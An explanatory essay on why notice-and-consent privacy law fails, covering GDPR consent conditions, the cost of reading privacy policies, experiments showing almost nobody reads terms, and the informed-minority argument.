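# The Failure of Notice and Consent in Data Privacy, and What It Predicts for AI

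## What notice and consent is, and what makes consent valid

Notice and consent is the legal model under which a company may collect and use people's personal data once it has told them what it does with the data and they have agreed. Americans usually call it "notice and choice". Much of the world's privacy law relies on this model, at least in part. People encounter it in the privacy policy at the bottom of a web page, the box under a sign-up form, and the banner that asks about cookies, which are small files that a website stores on a visitor's device and can read later.

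A reader in Lyon opens a newspaper's website to check on a rail strike. A banner covers the article with a message that the newspaper and its advertising partners want to store cookies on her laptop to count visitors and pick advertisements that match what she reads. The banner links to a longer policy, and together they are the notice. She clicks "Accept all", the banner goes away, and she reads about the strike.

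Her click gave two permissions. The first concerns her laptop. Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires a company to get a user's consent before storing information on their device or reading what is already there, so the newspaper could not lawfully have set its advertising cookies without her click. The second concerns what happens to the data afterwards. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Regulation (EU) 2016/679, bars a company from collecting, combining, sharing or storing personal data without a legal ground, and her consent is one such ground.

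The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's national privacy regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) that consent does not excuse an organization from the rest of the GDPR. The newspaper may still collect only what its stated purpose needs. If it later wants to use her reading history for something else, it has to ask her again or find another legal ground.

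### From a 1973 code to self-regulation

The notice and consent model is older than the web. In 1973 a committee advising the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, which proposed a code of five rules. *The Code of Fair Information Practices*, a page by the American privacy group EPIC, sets out most of them. Organisations should keep no secret systems of personal records. People should be able to find out what a record contains and how it is used, correct it, and stop data obtained for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. Organisations must make sure the data are reliable and guard against misuse. Consent appears in only one of the five rules, where it governs reuse. The code did not treat consent at the moment of collection as making everything done with the data afterwards acceptable.

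Congress based the Privacy Act of 1974, which binds federal agencies, largely on these practices, according to DON CIO's *Fair Information Practices* (2010), a page from the US Navy department's information office. In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, issued its own version, which became the basis of privacy law in many of them. The OECD's eight principles include limits on how much data an organisation may collect. According to the Centre for Internet and Society's *A Critique of Consent in Information Privacy*, the drafters of such codes meant consent to work alongside substantive rules like these, but it soon became the dominant mechanism and often the only one.

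Part of that narrowing happened at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, when commerce moved online. The FTC's *Fair Information Practice Principles*, a chapter of its 1998 report to Congress, condensed 25 years of codes into five principles: notice, choice or consent, access, security, and enforcement. They do not include a limit on collection. The FTC (1999) later described notice as the most fundamental of the five.

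The FTC did not at first want a general privacy law for the web. According to McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, it thought legislation might stifle a young and quickly changing internet, and it expected businesses to find better answers than its own staff could. Under its plan, companies would voluntarily publish privacy policies, customers would read them and favour the sites with the best protection, and competition would raise standards. No rule required a company to post a policy or governed its length, readability or content, so a policy could promise very little. The FTC's one strong power was that it could treat a company's failure to keep to its posted policy as a deceptive practice.

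Salon's *Let's Get This Straight* (1998) reported that an FTC survey of more than 1,400 websites had led the Commission to conclude that voluntary notice fell far short of what consumers needed. McDonald and Cranor report that 92% of American commercial sites in the survey collected some kind of data, and 14% gave comprehensive notice of what they did with it. More sites posted policies over the next year, but the FTC testified in July 1999 that only 10% of sites in one survey and 22% in another had implemented all four of notice, choice, access and security.

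In 2000 a majority of the commissioners changed course, and the FTC asked Congress to require those four practices by law. Commissioner Swindle objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, calling the report "embarrassingly flawed" and the turn to legislation an unwarranted reversal. Congress did not pass the law, and in 2008 McDonald and Cranor still described self-regulation as the framework in force.

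### The European standard

European law also uses notice and consent, but it sets conditions for consent to be valid. Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The "data subject" is the person the data describe, and the "controller" is the company that decides why and how to use the data. Most of this wording comes from a 1995 directive. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, moved "unambiguous" into the definition and added the requirement for an affirmative act.

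Article 7 adds four conditions:

- The controller must be able to demonstrate that the person consented.
- Where the request sits in a longer document, it must stand apart from the rest, in clear and plain language.
- The person may withdraw at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing.
- Anyone judging whether consent was free must take "utmost account" of whether the company made a service depend on consent to data use that the service does not need.

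Unlike the GDPR, the ePrivacy rule on cookies applies to any information on a device, whether or not it is personal data. It requires consent unless the storage or access is solely for transmitting a communication or is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested. A cookie that remembers the contents of a shopping basket falls under the second exception, but one that follows the shopper to other sites for advertising does not. The EDPB applies the GDPR's conditions for valid consent to this rule too.

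The arrangement may change, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to bring the cookie rules into a framework based on the GDPR (Schöttle and Calabro, 2025, *Digital Omnibus reshapes EU cookie rules but leaves banner fatigue largely intact*). The Council, which represents the member states, published its position on 18 June 2026. PPC Land reported that the European Parliament had not taken a position at that point.

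Under the GDPR, consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. A company may also process data because a contract with the person requires it, because a law obliges it to, to protect someone's vital interests, to carry out a public task, or to pursue "legitimate interests" that the person's own interests and rights do not override. IDPC's *Conditions for Valid Consent*, guidance from Malta's data protection authority, warns companies against treating consent as the best or default choice, since the law does not rank the six grounds. An online shop needs no consent to put a customer's address on her parcel, because the contract covers it. If the shop asked for consent anyway, it would be offering her a choice she does not have. Preventing fraud can count as a legitimate interest, and so can direct marketing, according to the GDPR's preamble. But the cookie rule has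 no exception for legitimate interests, so a website that wants to track its visitors for advertising has to ask for their consent.

### Opt-in and opt-out

The European rule is opt-in, meaning that a company may not proceed until the person says yes. Under the GDPR's preamble, silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not count as consent. The usual American rule is opt-out, under which a company may proceed until the person objects. If the reader of the strike story had opened the same site from Ohio, no general federal law would have required the newspaper to ask for her consent. It could have set its advertising cookies as the page loaded and linked to its privacy policy at the bottom. To object, she might have had to find a setting somewhere in that policy or read a different newspaper.

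The American approach has exceptions. In 1998, on the FTC's recommendation, Congress passed a law requiring a parent's consent before a site collects a young child's data. California's privacy law, in effect since 2020, gives residents a right to tell a business to stop selling their information, although this too is an opt-out. The practical difference between the two systems is that a visitor who ignores the question is treated as having refused in France and as having agreed in Ohio.

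### Four questions to put to every case

The European conditions are the stricter of the two sets, and they can be restated as four questions to ask about any request for permission.

*Did the person understand?* The EDPB considers consent informed only if the request tells people at least who the controller is, what each use of the data is for, what kinds of data are involved and that they can withdraw. In some cases it must also tell them whether a machine will make decisions about them and what risks arise if the data leave for a country without adequate protection. The language must be easy for an average person to follow, and a company may not rely on long policies full of legal jargon. These duties mostly concern the text of the request. A company can meet them with a page that nobody reads, so the test here is stricter than the legal condition. The person who clicked must have known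 what she was agreeing to.

Consent is free only if people can refuse without undue disadvantage. The EDPB illustrates this with examples. A photo-editing app that will not run unless users agree to location tracking and targeted advertising does not obtain free consent, because editing photos requires neither. Nor does a bank that closes a customer's account or raises her fee because she refuses to let outsiders use her payment details for marketing. The same is true of a website that hides its content until visitors click "Accept cookies". Employers can rarely rely on consent, since few employees would feel able to refuse, say, cameras in the workplace. But an employer who wants to film in the office may ask for consent if those who decline get an equivalent desk elsewhere in the building during filming.

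The word "undue" allows refusal to have some consequences. A shopper who withdraws consent to personalised offers can be limited to the general discounts. But if an app stops working properly when its user withdraws access to data it never needed, she has suffered a detriment, and her consent was never valid. A company can also defend a conditional offer by providing a genuinely equivalent service without the extra data use, but it can't rely on a competitor's service. Consent can also be invalid if a person gives it because she wrongly believes she would otherwise lose a service. In an example from the European Commission, an online film service also asks for customers' political beliefs or sexual orientation, and a customer may answer because she thinks she must in order to see the films.

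Consent must be specific to each purpose. If a retailer uses a single request to cover both its own marketing emails and the sharing of customers' details with other companies in its group, the consent is invalid for both. Each purpose must also be narrowly defined. The EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a short guide for organisations, rejects "improving user experience" as too vague. This condition is meant to stop purposes from widening after people have consented, which regulators call function creep. For example, a cable network with consent to use viewing habits to recommend films needs fresh consent before it lets third parties use them to target advertisements.

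A company must respect a person's answer to a consent request. The person must first have given one, and the European Data Protection Board does not accept scrolling down a page as an answer. If she says no, the company must not track her. If she says yes and later changes her mind, it must stop. The burden of proof lies with the company, which is sensible because a visitor who clicks "Reject" can seldom see what the site does next.

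Consent serves two legal purposes. It protects the reader in Lyon by giving her a chance to keep her reading habits to herself. It also allows the newspaper to do what would otherwise be unlawful, and leaves a record to show a regulator. If the consent is invalid, the EDPB writes, the person's control "becomes illusory" and the processing is unlawful. In practice, the company has a record of the click regardless of what the reader understood, and it keeps relying on that record until somebody challenges it.

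In *Planet49* (October 2019), the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. Planet49, an online gaming company, had used such a box in a promotional lottery to obtain players' consent to cookies. Anyone who left the tick alone counted as having agreed. A federation of German consumer organisations challenged this in court. Germany's Federal Supreme Court followed the European court's ruling in May 2020. Until then, the National Law Review reported, many had read a provision of German law as permitting opt-out consent.

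## What it would cost to read every privacy policy

People can know what they are agreeing to only if they read the notice or somebody tells them what is in it, and reading takes time. Aleecia McDonald, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, and Lorrie Cranor, who directed a laboratory on usable privacy and security there, tried to estimate how much. Tkacik (2017) reports in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies* that McDonald asked Cranor what would happen if everybody read every privacy policy on every website they visited. Cranor told her not to be ridiculous, since that would never happen.

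The FTC's plan for self-regulation relied on customers doing something close to reading every privacy policy. "The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies" (2008) therefore estimated the cost if every American internet user read the policy of each site they visited, word for word, once a year.

### The 2008 model

The model calculates the total time people would spend reading policies in a year as T = p × R × n, where p is the number of people online, R is the time it takes to read one policy, and n is the number of different sites a person visits in a year. The time for one person is R × n.

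To find R, McDonald and Cranor counted the words in the privacy policies of 75 websites, chosen from a list of those that AOL's search users clicked on most in October 2005. The policies ranged from 144 to 7,669 words. The median was 2,514, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute, a typical speed for someone with a high-school education. For a low estimate, they used the average length of the policies below the median, 2,071 words or eight minutes, and for a high estimate, the average of those above it, 3,112 words or twelve minutes.

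Finding n was harder, because nobody had counted how many sites people visit in a year. The research firm Nielsen had monthly figures, which showed that the average American user visited 119 different sites at home and 66 at work in March 2008. McDonald and Cranor estimated that 14 sites appeared in both counts, which left 171. Multiplying by twelve would have counted a site visited every month twelve times, so they used Nielsen's weekly figures to correct for repeat visits. People visited 40 sites a week at home. Four weeks without repeats would have made 160 sites, but the monthly count was 119, or 74% of that. The same ratio at work was 66%. They assumed that these ratios also held between twelve months and a year, and arrived at 467 sites at work and 995 at home, or 1,462 in all.

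At ten minutes each, reading 1,462 policies would take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day. Americans at the time spent an estimated 72 minutes a day online. The low estimate, which assumes 1,354 sites and eight minutes per policy, is 181 hours a year, and the high estimate, which assumes 1,518 sites and twelve minutes, is 304. For the 221 million Americans then online, the central estimate comes to about 54 billion hours a year.

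McDonald and Cranor give 244 hours in their table of results but "approximately 201 hours" in their conclusion. The 244 is correct because it follows from their inputs, as does the dollar cost printed beside the 201. The 201 probably comes from an earlier draft. Quinn's October 2008 news item, *You Can't Afford to Read the Fine Print*, gave 200 hours a person and a national cost of $365 billion, less than half the total in the published paper.

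### Skimming instead of reading

Few people read a legal text from start to finish, so McDonald and Cranor also timed people searching for specific answers. They gave 212 online participants one of six policies, ranging from 928 to 6,329 words, and five multiple-choice questions about it, such as whether the company could put them on an email marketing list. They removed 44 outliers whose times were implausibly long, for example five hours for a 20-minute task. They kept the very fast participants because they preferred to underestimate the time.

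On policies of about 2,500 words, participants needed a median of 23 to 24 minutes to answer all five questions, more than twice the model's ten-minute estimate for reading such a policy in full. McDonald and Cranor did not use these times, because they could have made the total as large as they liked by adding questions. They used only the first question, which asked for the company's street address. The address was in the last few lines of every policy, so participants had to go through the whole text to find it. This took 6.3 minutes in their central estimate, which comes to 154 hours a year, with a range of 81 to 293 hours.

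Finding an address in a policy doesn't require understanding what the company does with data, so 154 hours is a minimum. If each of the 1,462 policies took the 23 minutes needed to answer the five questions, the total would be 560 hours a year. The reading estimate of 244 hours is between the two, and it is low for anyone who wants to be able to answer questions about the policies afterwards.

### Putting a price on the time

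McDonald and Cranor valued reading time at its opportunity cost, the value of whatever else people could have done with it. They estimated that an hour at work costs the employer twice the wage, including overheads. For an hour of leisure, they used about a quarter of take-home pay, as suggested by studies of what people will pay to save time. At the average American wage of $17.93 an hour in March 2008, an hour of reading cost $35.86 at work and $4.48 at home.

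"The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies" estimates that the 467 policies a person would read at work each year would take about 78 hours and cost $2,791. The 995 policies at home would take about 166 hours and cost $743. The total is $3,534 a person, or $781 billion for the country, with a range from $560 billion to $1.1 trillion. American companies spent about $21 billion on online advertising in 2007, and the paper calls the balance between the value of users' time and the industry's gain "out of kilter". It concedes that the size of the advertising market understates the sales that advertising brings in.

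The dollar estimate is the weakest part of the model. Less than a third of the assumed reading hours are at work, but they account for almost four-fifths of the cost. If people did all their reading at home, the same 244 hours would cost about $1,100 a person and $240 billion nationally. That is still more than ten times the advertising market, but the $781 billion figure depends mostly on an assumption about where people read.

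### Policies since 2008

Wagner (2022), in *Privacy Policies Across the Ages*, repeated the calculation with newer policies. She collected 56,416 different policy texts from 1996 to 2021, most of them through the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The average policy had 1,146 words in 2000, 2,159 in March 2011 and 4,191 in March 2021. A policy of average length in 2021 takes 17 minutes to read, and the longest, Microsoft's, takes 152 minutes. She estimated that reading every policy a person encounters in a year would take more than 400 hours, compared with 190 hours in 2008 by her own method.

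Wagner's total still uses the 2008 figure of 1,462 sites visited, but browsing has changed since Nielsen's survey, with much of it moving into phone apps. Her 400 hours therefore show how much longer policies have become, but are poor evidence of how long a user today would spend reading them.

*Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021) found much shorter policies in a larger collection of about 910,000 documents from 108,499 websites. The median was 876 words in early 2009 and 1,522 in late 2019. Part of the gap comes from comparing these medians with Wagner's means, which a few very long policies pull upward. But the means differ too. In March 2019 the mean was 2,178 words in the Amos collection and 3,599 in Wagner's. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of sites. Wagner drew mainly on the thousand or so most popular sites of each year, while Amos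 and colleagues included any English-language site that had ever ranked in the top 100,000 between 2009 and 2019. Popular sites have longer policies, with a median of 3,303 words for the top thousand in 2018. Wagner also followed links from short summaries to the full text, which would raise her count.

McDonald and Cranor assumed that every site's policy was as long as is typical of 75 popular sites. Someone who visits 1,462 sites in a year visits many less popular ones, so they probably overstated the length of many of the policies she would have to read. Wagner's average has the same problem. The median from Amos and colleagues is too low, because it gives a rarely visited hobby site the same weight as Google. The right length for one person's list of sites is probably somewhere in between.

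Both studies agree that policies have roughly doubled in a decade and become harder to read. Wagner used the Flesch Reading Ease score, which subtracts points for long sentences and long words:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The median privacy policy of 2021 scored 31.8 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, where plain English scores above 60 and a text below 30 suits university graduates. A text that averages 27 words a sentence and 1.75 syllables a word scores about 31. Only 6.7% of the 2021 policies scored above 45, the standard that Florida sets for insurance policies. The formula doesn't measure layout or the difficulty of the ideas, but these scores are some reason to think that people read privacy policies more slowly than 250 words a minute.

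AI companies' policies are about as long as those of other popular services. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 74 successive versions of policies from companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The mean length was 3,346 words, or 13 minutes' reading, and the median was 2,901. They describe the mean as 53.6% higher than for ordinary software, but they compare it with a 2019 mean of 2,178 words. Wagner's average for 2021 was already well above 3,346, so the difference may owe more to the date and the choice of sites than to AI.

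Their finding that the terms are scattered across documents matters more. By their count, Anthropic's policy came with 24 help articles, an addendum and two sets of further terms, so a reader who wants to know whether her conversations will train a model may have to look in several places. The median policy in 2025 required nearly 16 years of schooling to understand. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added AI tools that answer questions about their documents, which could cut the reading time if the answers are reliable.

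*The cost of managing your privacy* (Gupta and Campbell, 2024), a report for Australia's Consumer Policy Research Centre, is based on nine people's logs of every website and app they used over 24 hours in May 2024. The average policy had 13,323 words, and reading all of one day's policies would have taken 14 hours at 238 words a minute.

There is reason to be cautious about this average. The fourth-longest policy in the report has 12,962 words, which is less than the average. The average can be that high only if a few very long policies, above all Microsoft's at 90,119 words, were counted again each time somebody opened the service. Participants did log a site again when they opened it on a second device, and they included cookie policies in the word count. Nine people, some of them staff of consumer and digital-rights groups, are also too few to represent a country.

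They also measured the time it takes to act on what one has read, which McDonald and Cranor left out. The Australian participants spent an average of 27.4 minutes that day finding and changing privacy settings.

### How many policies a person needs to read

The estimate depends most on the number of sites people visit, and the 2008 figure for that is shaky. Dark Reading's *Research paper seeks to quantify loss of time*, a report on the draft, gave a range from 16 to 444 hours. The low end assumes 119 sites a year, as if people visited no new sites after the first month. The high end assumes 2,220, the combined monthly home and work counts multiplied by twelve, as if people visited entirely new sites every month. The published range of 181 to 304 hours is narrower because it includes a correction for repeat visits, which the authors called only a reasonable starting point.

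The monthly figures have another problem. Nielsen also reported that each person visited an average of 105 sites a month across home and work together. McDonald and Cranor treated the 105 as sites that people visit only at home, and added the work sites to reach 171. But the combined average can be lower than the home average of 119 only if the two cover different groups of people, for instance because many users go online in just one of the two places. If 105 is the better figure for a typical user, the same method gives about 900 sites and 150 hours a year.

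The table shows how far the annual total moves with the two uncertain inputs, at 250 words a minute.

| Length of a policy | 1,462 sites | 900 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1,522 words (Amos and colleagues, median, 2019) | 148 hours | 91 hours |
| 2,514 words (McDonald and Cranor, median, 2008) | 244 hours | 150 hours |
| 4,191 words (Wagner, mean, 2021) | 408 hours | 251 hours |

A person might read only the policies that companies ask her to accept, and skip those of sites she only visits. The Australian consumer group CHOICE estimates that the typical Australian has 116 such policies. Reading them all would take just over 31 hours, according to CHOICE's *Average Australian must consent to 467,000 words worth of privacy policies*. That is about an eighth of the 2008 estimate.

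Companies that own several sites often use one policy for all of them, as McDonald and Cranor acknowledged. Amos and colleagues removed 61,220 duplicates where sites shared a policy address, about 6% of the documents they had at that stage. Shared policies probably reduce an individual's reading by more than that, because people spend much of their time on services from a few big firms. But a fifth of the sites in the Amos collection linked to at least one further policy, usually from another company such as Google.

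A more basic objection is that no sensible person would try to read every policy. She might read her bank's and her health app's and skip a recipe site's. At McDonald and Cranor's prices, reading one ten-minute policy at home costs 75 cents, which is little for someone worried about a particular company. But it is hard to know which policies to read. The recipe site may share data with more companies than the bank does, and a visitor can find that out only by reading its policy.

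The model also leaves out benefits. McDonald and Cranor estimated the cost of reading privacy policies but not the value of what people would gain from it, so the $781 billion figure does not show that reading policies is a waste of time, or that targeted advertising does more harm than good. The gain may often be small, because the policies leave things out. For example, many don't mention web beacons, which are invisible images that tell another company when someone visits a site. Amos and colleagues cite a measurement that found web beacons on 94.6% of the 10,000 most popular sites, yet only 25.8% of the policies in their own collection mentioned them in 2019. The two samples differ, and some sites may leave the explanation to the other company's policy, but these differences probably don't account for the whole gap.

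None of these corrections supports the argument McDonald and Cranor most wanted to answer, some companies' claim that customers who do not read privacy policies don't care about privacy. Even if reading them all took 31 hours, most of a working week, a person who cares a great deal about privacy would have good reason to leave most policies unread, so her failure to read them is weak evidence of what she wants and equally weak evidence that she understood and agreed.

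McDonald and Cranor also doubted that a law requiring more disclosure would help much, since it would lengthen documents that most consumers do not read. The GDPR required both more disclosure and plain language. Wagner found that policies mentioning the GDPR grew by an average of 928 words between March and June 2018, as the regulation took effect, while other policies barely changed.

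## Who reads the terms: the experiment with a fictitious social network

Few people would spend 244 hours a year reading privacy policies. To find out how much of them people do read, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invented a social network called NameDrop and asked 543 undergraduates to join it. The title of their paper, *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, refers to the statement "I agree to the terms and conditions".

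The students were taking a communication class, and the researchers told them that their university was evaluating a new site. Signing up involved two documents modelled on those of sites like LinkedIn and Facebook. The privacy policy had 7,977 words and the terms of service 4,316, according to IBTimes UK. At a normal reading speed, the policy takes about half an hour to read and the terms about a quarter of an hour.

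Students could skip the privacy policy by choosing a quick-join option, which counted as agreeing to it, and 74% did. The others kept it open for an average of 73 seconds. The terms of service had no such shortcut, so every student saw them, for an average of 51 seconds. The median for each document was only 14 seconds, because a few slower readers pulled both averages up. In total, 97% of students agreed to the policy and 93% to the terms.

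UConn Today's *The Privacy Paradox*, an article from Oeldorf-Hirsch's university, describes two clauses that the researchers planted in the terms. One allowed NameDrop to share all its data with third parties, including the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, with a warning that this could affect a user's chances of getting a job, a bank loan or a university place. The other required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. For users without children, the obligation ran until 2050. When students described their concerns, nine mentioned the child clause, eleven raised data sharing, and one named the NSA. The quick-join option can't explain why so few mentioned the clauses, because they were in the terms, which nobody could skip.

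The study reports that 98% missed the clauses, but it counted anyone who did not write about them as having missed them. Some students may have noticed the child clause, taken it for a joke and said nothing. About 38 students declined the terms, and at least 29 of them did not mention the child clause.

### What the setting limits

A single class of undergraduates cannot represent everyone who signs up for things online. *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) partly addressed this with a similar test on 500 paid American participants aged 50 and over. Of these, 77.6% skipped the privacy policy. The 112 people who opened it spent a mean of 70 seconds on it and a median of 24. In place of the child clause, the terms required every user to give NameDrop a kidney within six months and pay for the surgery. Four people mentioned this requirement. One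 person mentioned that the privacy policy also allowed NameDrop to switch on a user's camera or microphone without further notice.

Age made little difference, but both studies used an invented site. The students had reason to trust that their own university would not expose them to harm. The older participants knew they could delete the account after the review, and people paid to complete an online survey have a reason to hurry. Someone about to give a real company her medical records has more reason to look at the policy. The setting may also have made it easier to refuse, because everyone moved on to the next page whatever they answered. Of the 112 older participants who opened the policy, 43 rejected it.

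Participants' comments suggest why they didn't read. One student called dealing with privacy pages "a hassle" when the site offered something more interesting. Obar (2016) argued in a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner that shorter, clearer or fewer policies would not be enough, because people see any notice as an obstacle between them and their friends. There is some evidence that length matters, though. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe a 2013 experiment in which almost 80% of the people who saw only a checkbox and a link ticked the box without opening the policy. Those shown the 451-word policy on the page looked at it for close to a minute.

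Others may prefer not to know. Svirsky's *Privacy and Information Avoidance* reports an experiment in which many people's choices showed that they valued privacy, yet some of the same people avoided finding out whether they were about to lose it.

### Software shoppers and visitors to public websites

Records of ordinary browsing avoid the problems of an artificial setting. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) used data from a research company whose panel of American households had agreed to install a program that logged every web page they opened and how long it stayed open. In January 2007, 45,091 of these households visited the sites of 66 companies that sold software online or gave it away. The researchers found the address of every end-user licence agreement on those sites and counted how often anyone opened one. These contracts set out what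 a customer may do with the software and what the company owes her if it fails.

Many visitors had no intention of buying anything, so Bakos and colleagues tried three definitions of a shopper, which made little difference to the result: someone who viewed at least two pages, someone who viewed at least five, and someone who had started to check out. On the loosest definition, shoppers opened the licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to companies that charged for software, or 0.05%. The highest rate was 0.17%, among people who started to check out at some point in the month, but that was only six people out of 3,534. Any view longer than a second counted as opening the licence. The median viewing time was 29 seconds, while an average licence takes eight to ten minutes to read. The version of the study published in 2014 covered 90 companies and again found that one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened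 the licence.

The study covered software licences, not privacy policies, and left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" at the checkout, so it measured only unprompted reading. Prompting may not help much, since Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a later analysis which found that such clicks did not increase reading. Shoppers did not get the information elsewhere either. Bakos and colleagues checked visits to 25 popular review and technology news sites and found three people who had opened a page with information about licence agreements.

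In 2024 the law firm Linklaters published figures on the reading of privacy notices, drawn from freedom-of-information requests to nearly 20 British public bodies. About 2.8% of visitors to the National Health Service website opened its privacy notice, compared with 3.7% at the British Council and 0.01% at the Office for National Statistics. The average visit to a notice lasted 48 seconds, long enough to read about 200 words, while the average notice had 7,400. Visits to the 22,000-word notice of the Information Commissioner, Britain's privacy regulator, averaged 28 seconds.

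Linklaters did not know how each body had produced its numbers, and the sample was small and included only public bodies. Still, the higher rates are well above those for software licences, and the NHS notice had 1.2 million views in a year. People may look more often where health is involved. They do not stay long enough to read much, and some of the 48 seconds will come from browser tabs left open.

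### Could a few careful readers protect everyone?

Low readership would matter less if a few readers could protect the rest. The law professor Alan Schwartz and the economist Louis Wilde set out this informed-minority argument in 1979. Suppose some buyers compare contract terms and walk away from bad ones. A seller who can't tell these buyers from the others has to offer everyone the same contract. If there are enough careful buyers, losing them costs the seller more than it gains by exploiting everybody else, so it offers good terms to all. American judges have reasoned similarly. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Judge Frank Easterbrook enforced a licence that the buyer found inside the software package, on the ground that competition among sellers protects consumers.

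How many readers the argument needs depends on what good terms cost. In a simplified form of the model that Bakos and colleagues use, a share γ of buyers read the terms and buy only if these are good, while everyone else buys either way. Let p be the price, c_G the cost of supplying the product with good terms and c_B the cost with bad ones. Good terms pay when

p − c_G ≥ (1 − γ) × (p − c_B)

The left side is the profit per buyer if everyone buys on good terms. The right side is the profit if the seller offers bad terms and the buyers who read them leave. Rearranging gives γ ≥ (c_G − c_B) / (p − c_B).

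Suppose a program sells for $50 and costs almost nothing to copy, and a year of decent customer support adds $10 per customer, or $10,000 for 1,000 buyers. If one of those buyers reads the contract and leaves because it offers no support, the seller loses $50. Offering support would save the seller money only if more than 200 buyers, or 20%, would otherwise leave. Bakos and colleagues also estimated 20%, based on software companies typically charging 25% to 30% of a product's price for maintenance and support, and on the assumption that providing it costs somewhat less. In an example by Schwartz and Wilde, 20% to 30% of buyers must be informed. The share that opened the licence was around 0.1%.

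Support is among the more expensive terms in a software contract, and a seller can profit from offering cheaper terms even if fewer buyers read them. But if one buyer in 1,000 reads the contract, a seller would gain only from terms that cost less than 0.1% of the price, which is five cents on a $50 program.

The same arithmetic applies to a free website, with advertising revenue in place of the price. If tracking brings in a fifth of what the site earns from each visitor, a fifth of its visitors would have to read the policy and leave before dropping tracking became profitable. If its visitors were as attentive as the British Council's, the site would give up only practices worth less than 3.7% of its revenue. Even that assumes that everybody who opened the notice read it, understood it and left because of it.

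These numbers don't prove that contract terms are bad. Bakos and colleagues note that a seller may also behave well to protect its reputation. Shoppers in their data were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of those offering free software, which suggests that they trusted the well-known names. Earlier research they review also found that few online retailers used extremely one-sided terms. Readers can also have an effect without being customers who walk away. Linklaters notes that privacy activists follow the policies of large technology companies closely, and that changes to them have set off complaints and regulatory investigations. This scrutiny is a real check on Google or Meta, but it probably does little about the thousands of smaller sites whose policies activists won't read.

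The argument also requires that careful readers have a better alternative, and for privacy they often don't. Wayne State University law professor Rothchild (2018) compared the privacy policies of the 25 most-visited commercial websites and the ten most popular commercial apps.

| Practice | Websites (of 25) | Apps (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Collects the user's location | 25 | 10 |
| Lets advertising networks collect data | 24 | 10 |
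| Collects a unique identifier for the device | 23 | 10 |
| Shares data with third parties, generally for targeted advertising | 23 | 9 |

Rothchild concludes that users have a choice in name only, since the one way to keep their data is to avoid online commerce. Uniform terms alone would not refute the informed-minority argument, because a market that worked well would also push sellers towards the same terms, the ones buyers want. But the content of these policies makes that explanation hard to believe. If careful readers were shaping them, at least a few popular sites should be competing for those readers by collecting less. The sample is small and consists of the largest sites, most of which rely on advertising, so a privacy-minded reader may find better terms at smaller or paid services.

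The FTC's plan from the 1990s relied on customers rewarding the sites with the best protection. Rothchild's comparison suggests that people have little reason to read policies that are all alike, and because nobody reads them, companies have little reason to improve them.

### Reading and understanding

Surveys are an unreliable measure of how much people read. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch also asked their older participants how long they had spent on the privacy policies of real social networks when they joined. The participants reported more than 16 minutes for Facebook and Instagram, compared with 70 seconds among those who opened NameDrop's policy. The researchers also cite a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which 65% of Americans over 50 said they read privacy policies.

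Consumer credit offers an early test of what people know after a company has informed them. Bakos and colleagues cite a 1971 study of the Truth in Lending Act, an American law that made lenders disclose the cost of a loan in a standard form. The share of families who could accurately estimate the interest rate on their own loans rose from about 14% before the Act to 21% after it. The disclosure helped, but most borrowers still didn't know this one number, which directly affected what they paid. A privacy policy contains dozens of terms whose effects are harder to see.

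Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, tested how well people understand a privacy policy when they consent to it. They asked 293 parents of children aged three to eight to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app, and showed them its privacy policy in one of six designs. Every parent had to scroll to the end of the text. Some designs added highlighting, plain-language explanations, or short sections with a minimum time on each page. One group also saw seven slides that repeated the main terms. All the parents then answered six questions without being able to look back, and needed at least five correct answers to pass.

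The slides produced the best result on the first attempt, when 41.7% of parents passed a short quiz on the policy's main points. These parents had just scrolled through the policy and then seen those points again. No design did significantly better than plain text after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Three of the designs let parents consent whatever their score, and 97.3% of the parents who failed under those designs agreed.

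That last figure needs some care because, before deciding, parents in those three designs saw the correct answers to the questions they had got wrong. They were therefore better informed when they agreed than when they took the quiz. The decision was also hypothetical, and a parent may reasonably accept a children's app without remembering each term. But the parents who failed had scrolled through the whole policy, which is more than most of NameDrop's users did.

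In the other three designs, parents who failed the quiz had to review the material and retake the quiz, and they could not consent if they failed a second time. Of those who retook it, 66.4% improved their score. The more structured designs also took more time, which a company competing for sign-ups has little reason to accept.

A simpler approach would be to tell people less. *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes that a company could enforce an unfavourable term that customers don't expect only if it disclosed the term in a standard warning box, with the most important terms first. The box would have to leave out terms that meet or exceed expectations, so that people have a reason to look at it. Under this rule, NameDrop would have had to list its first-born child clause at the top of the box.

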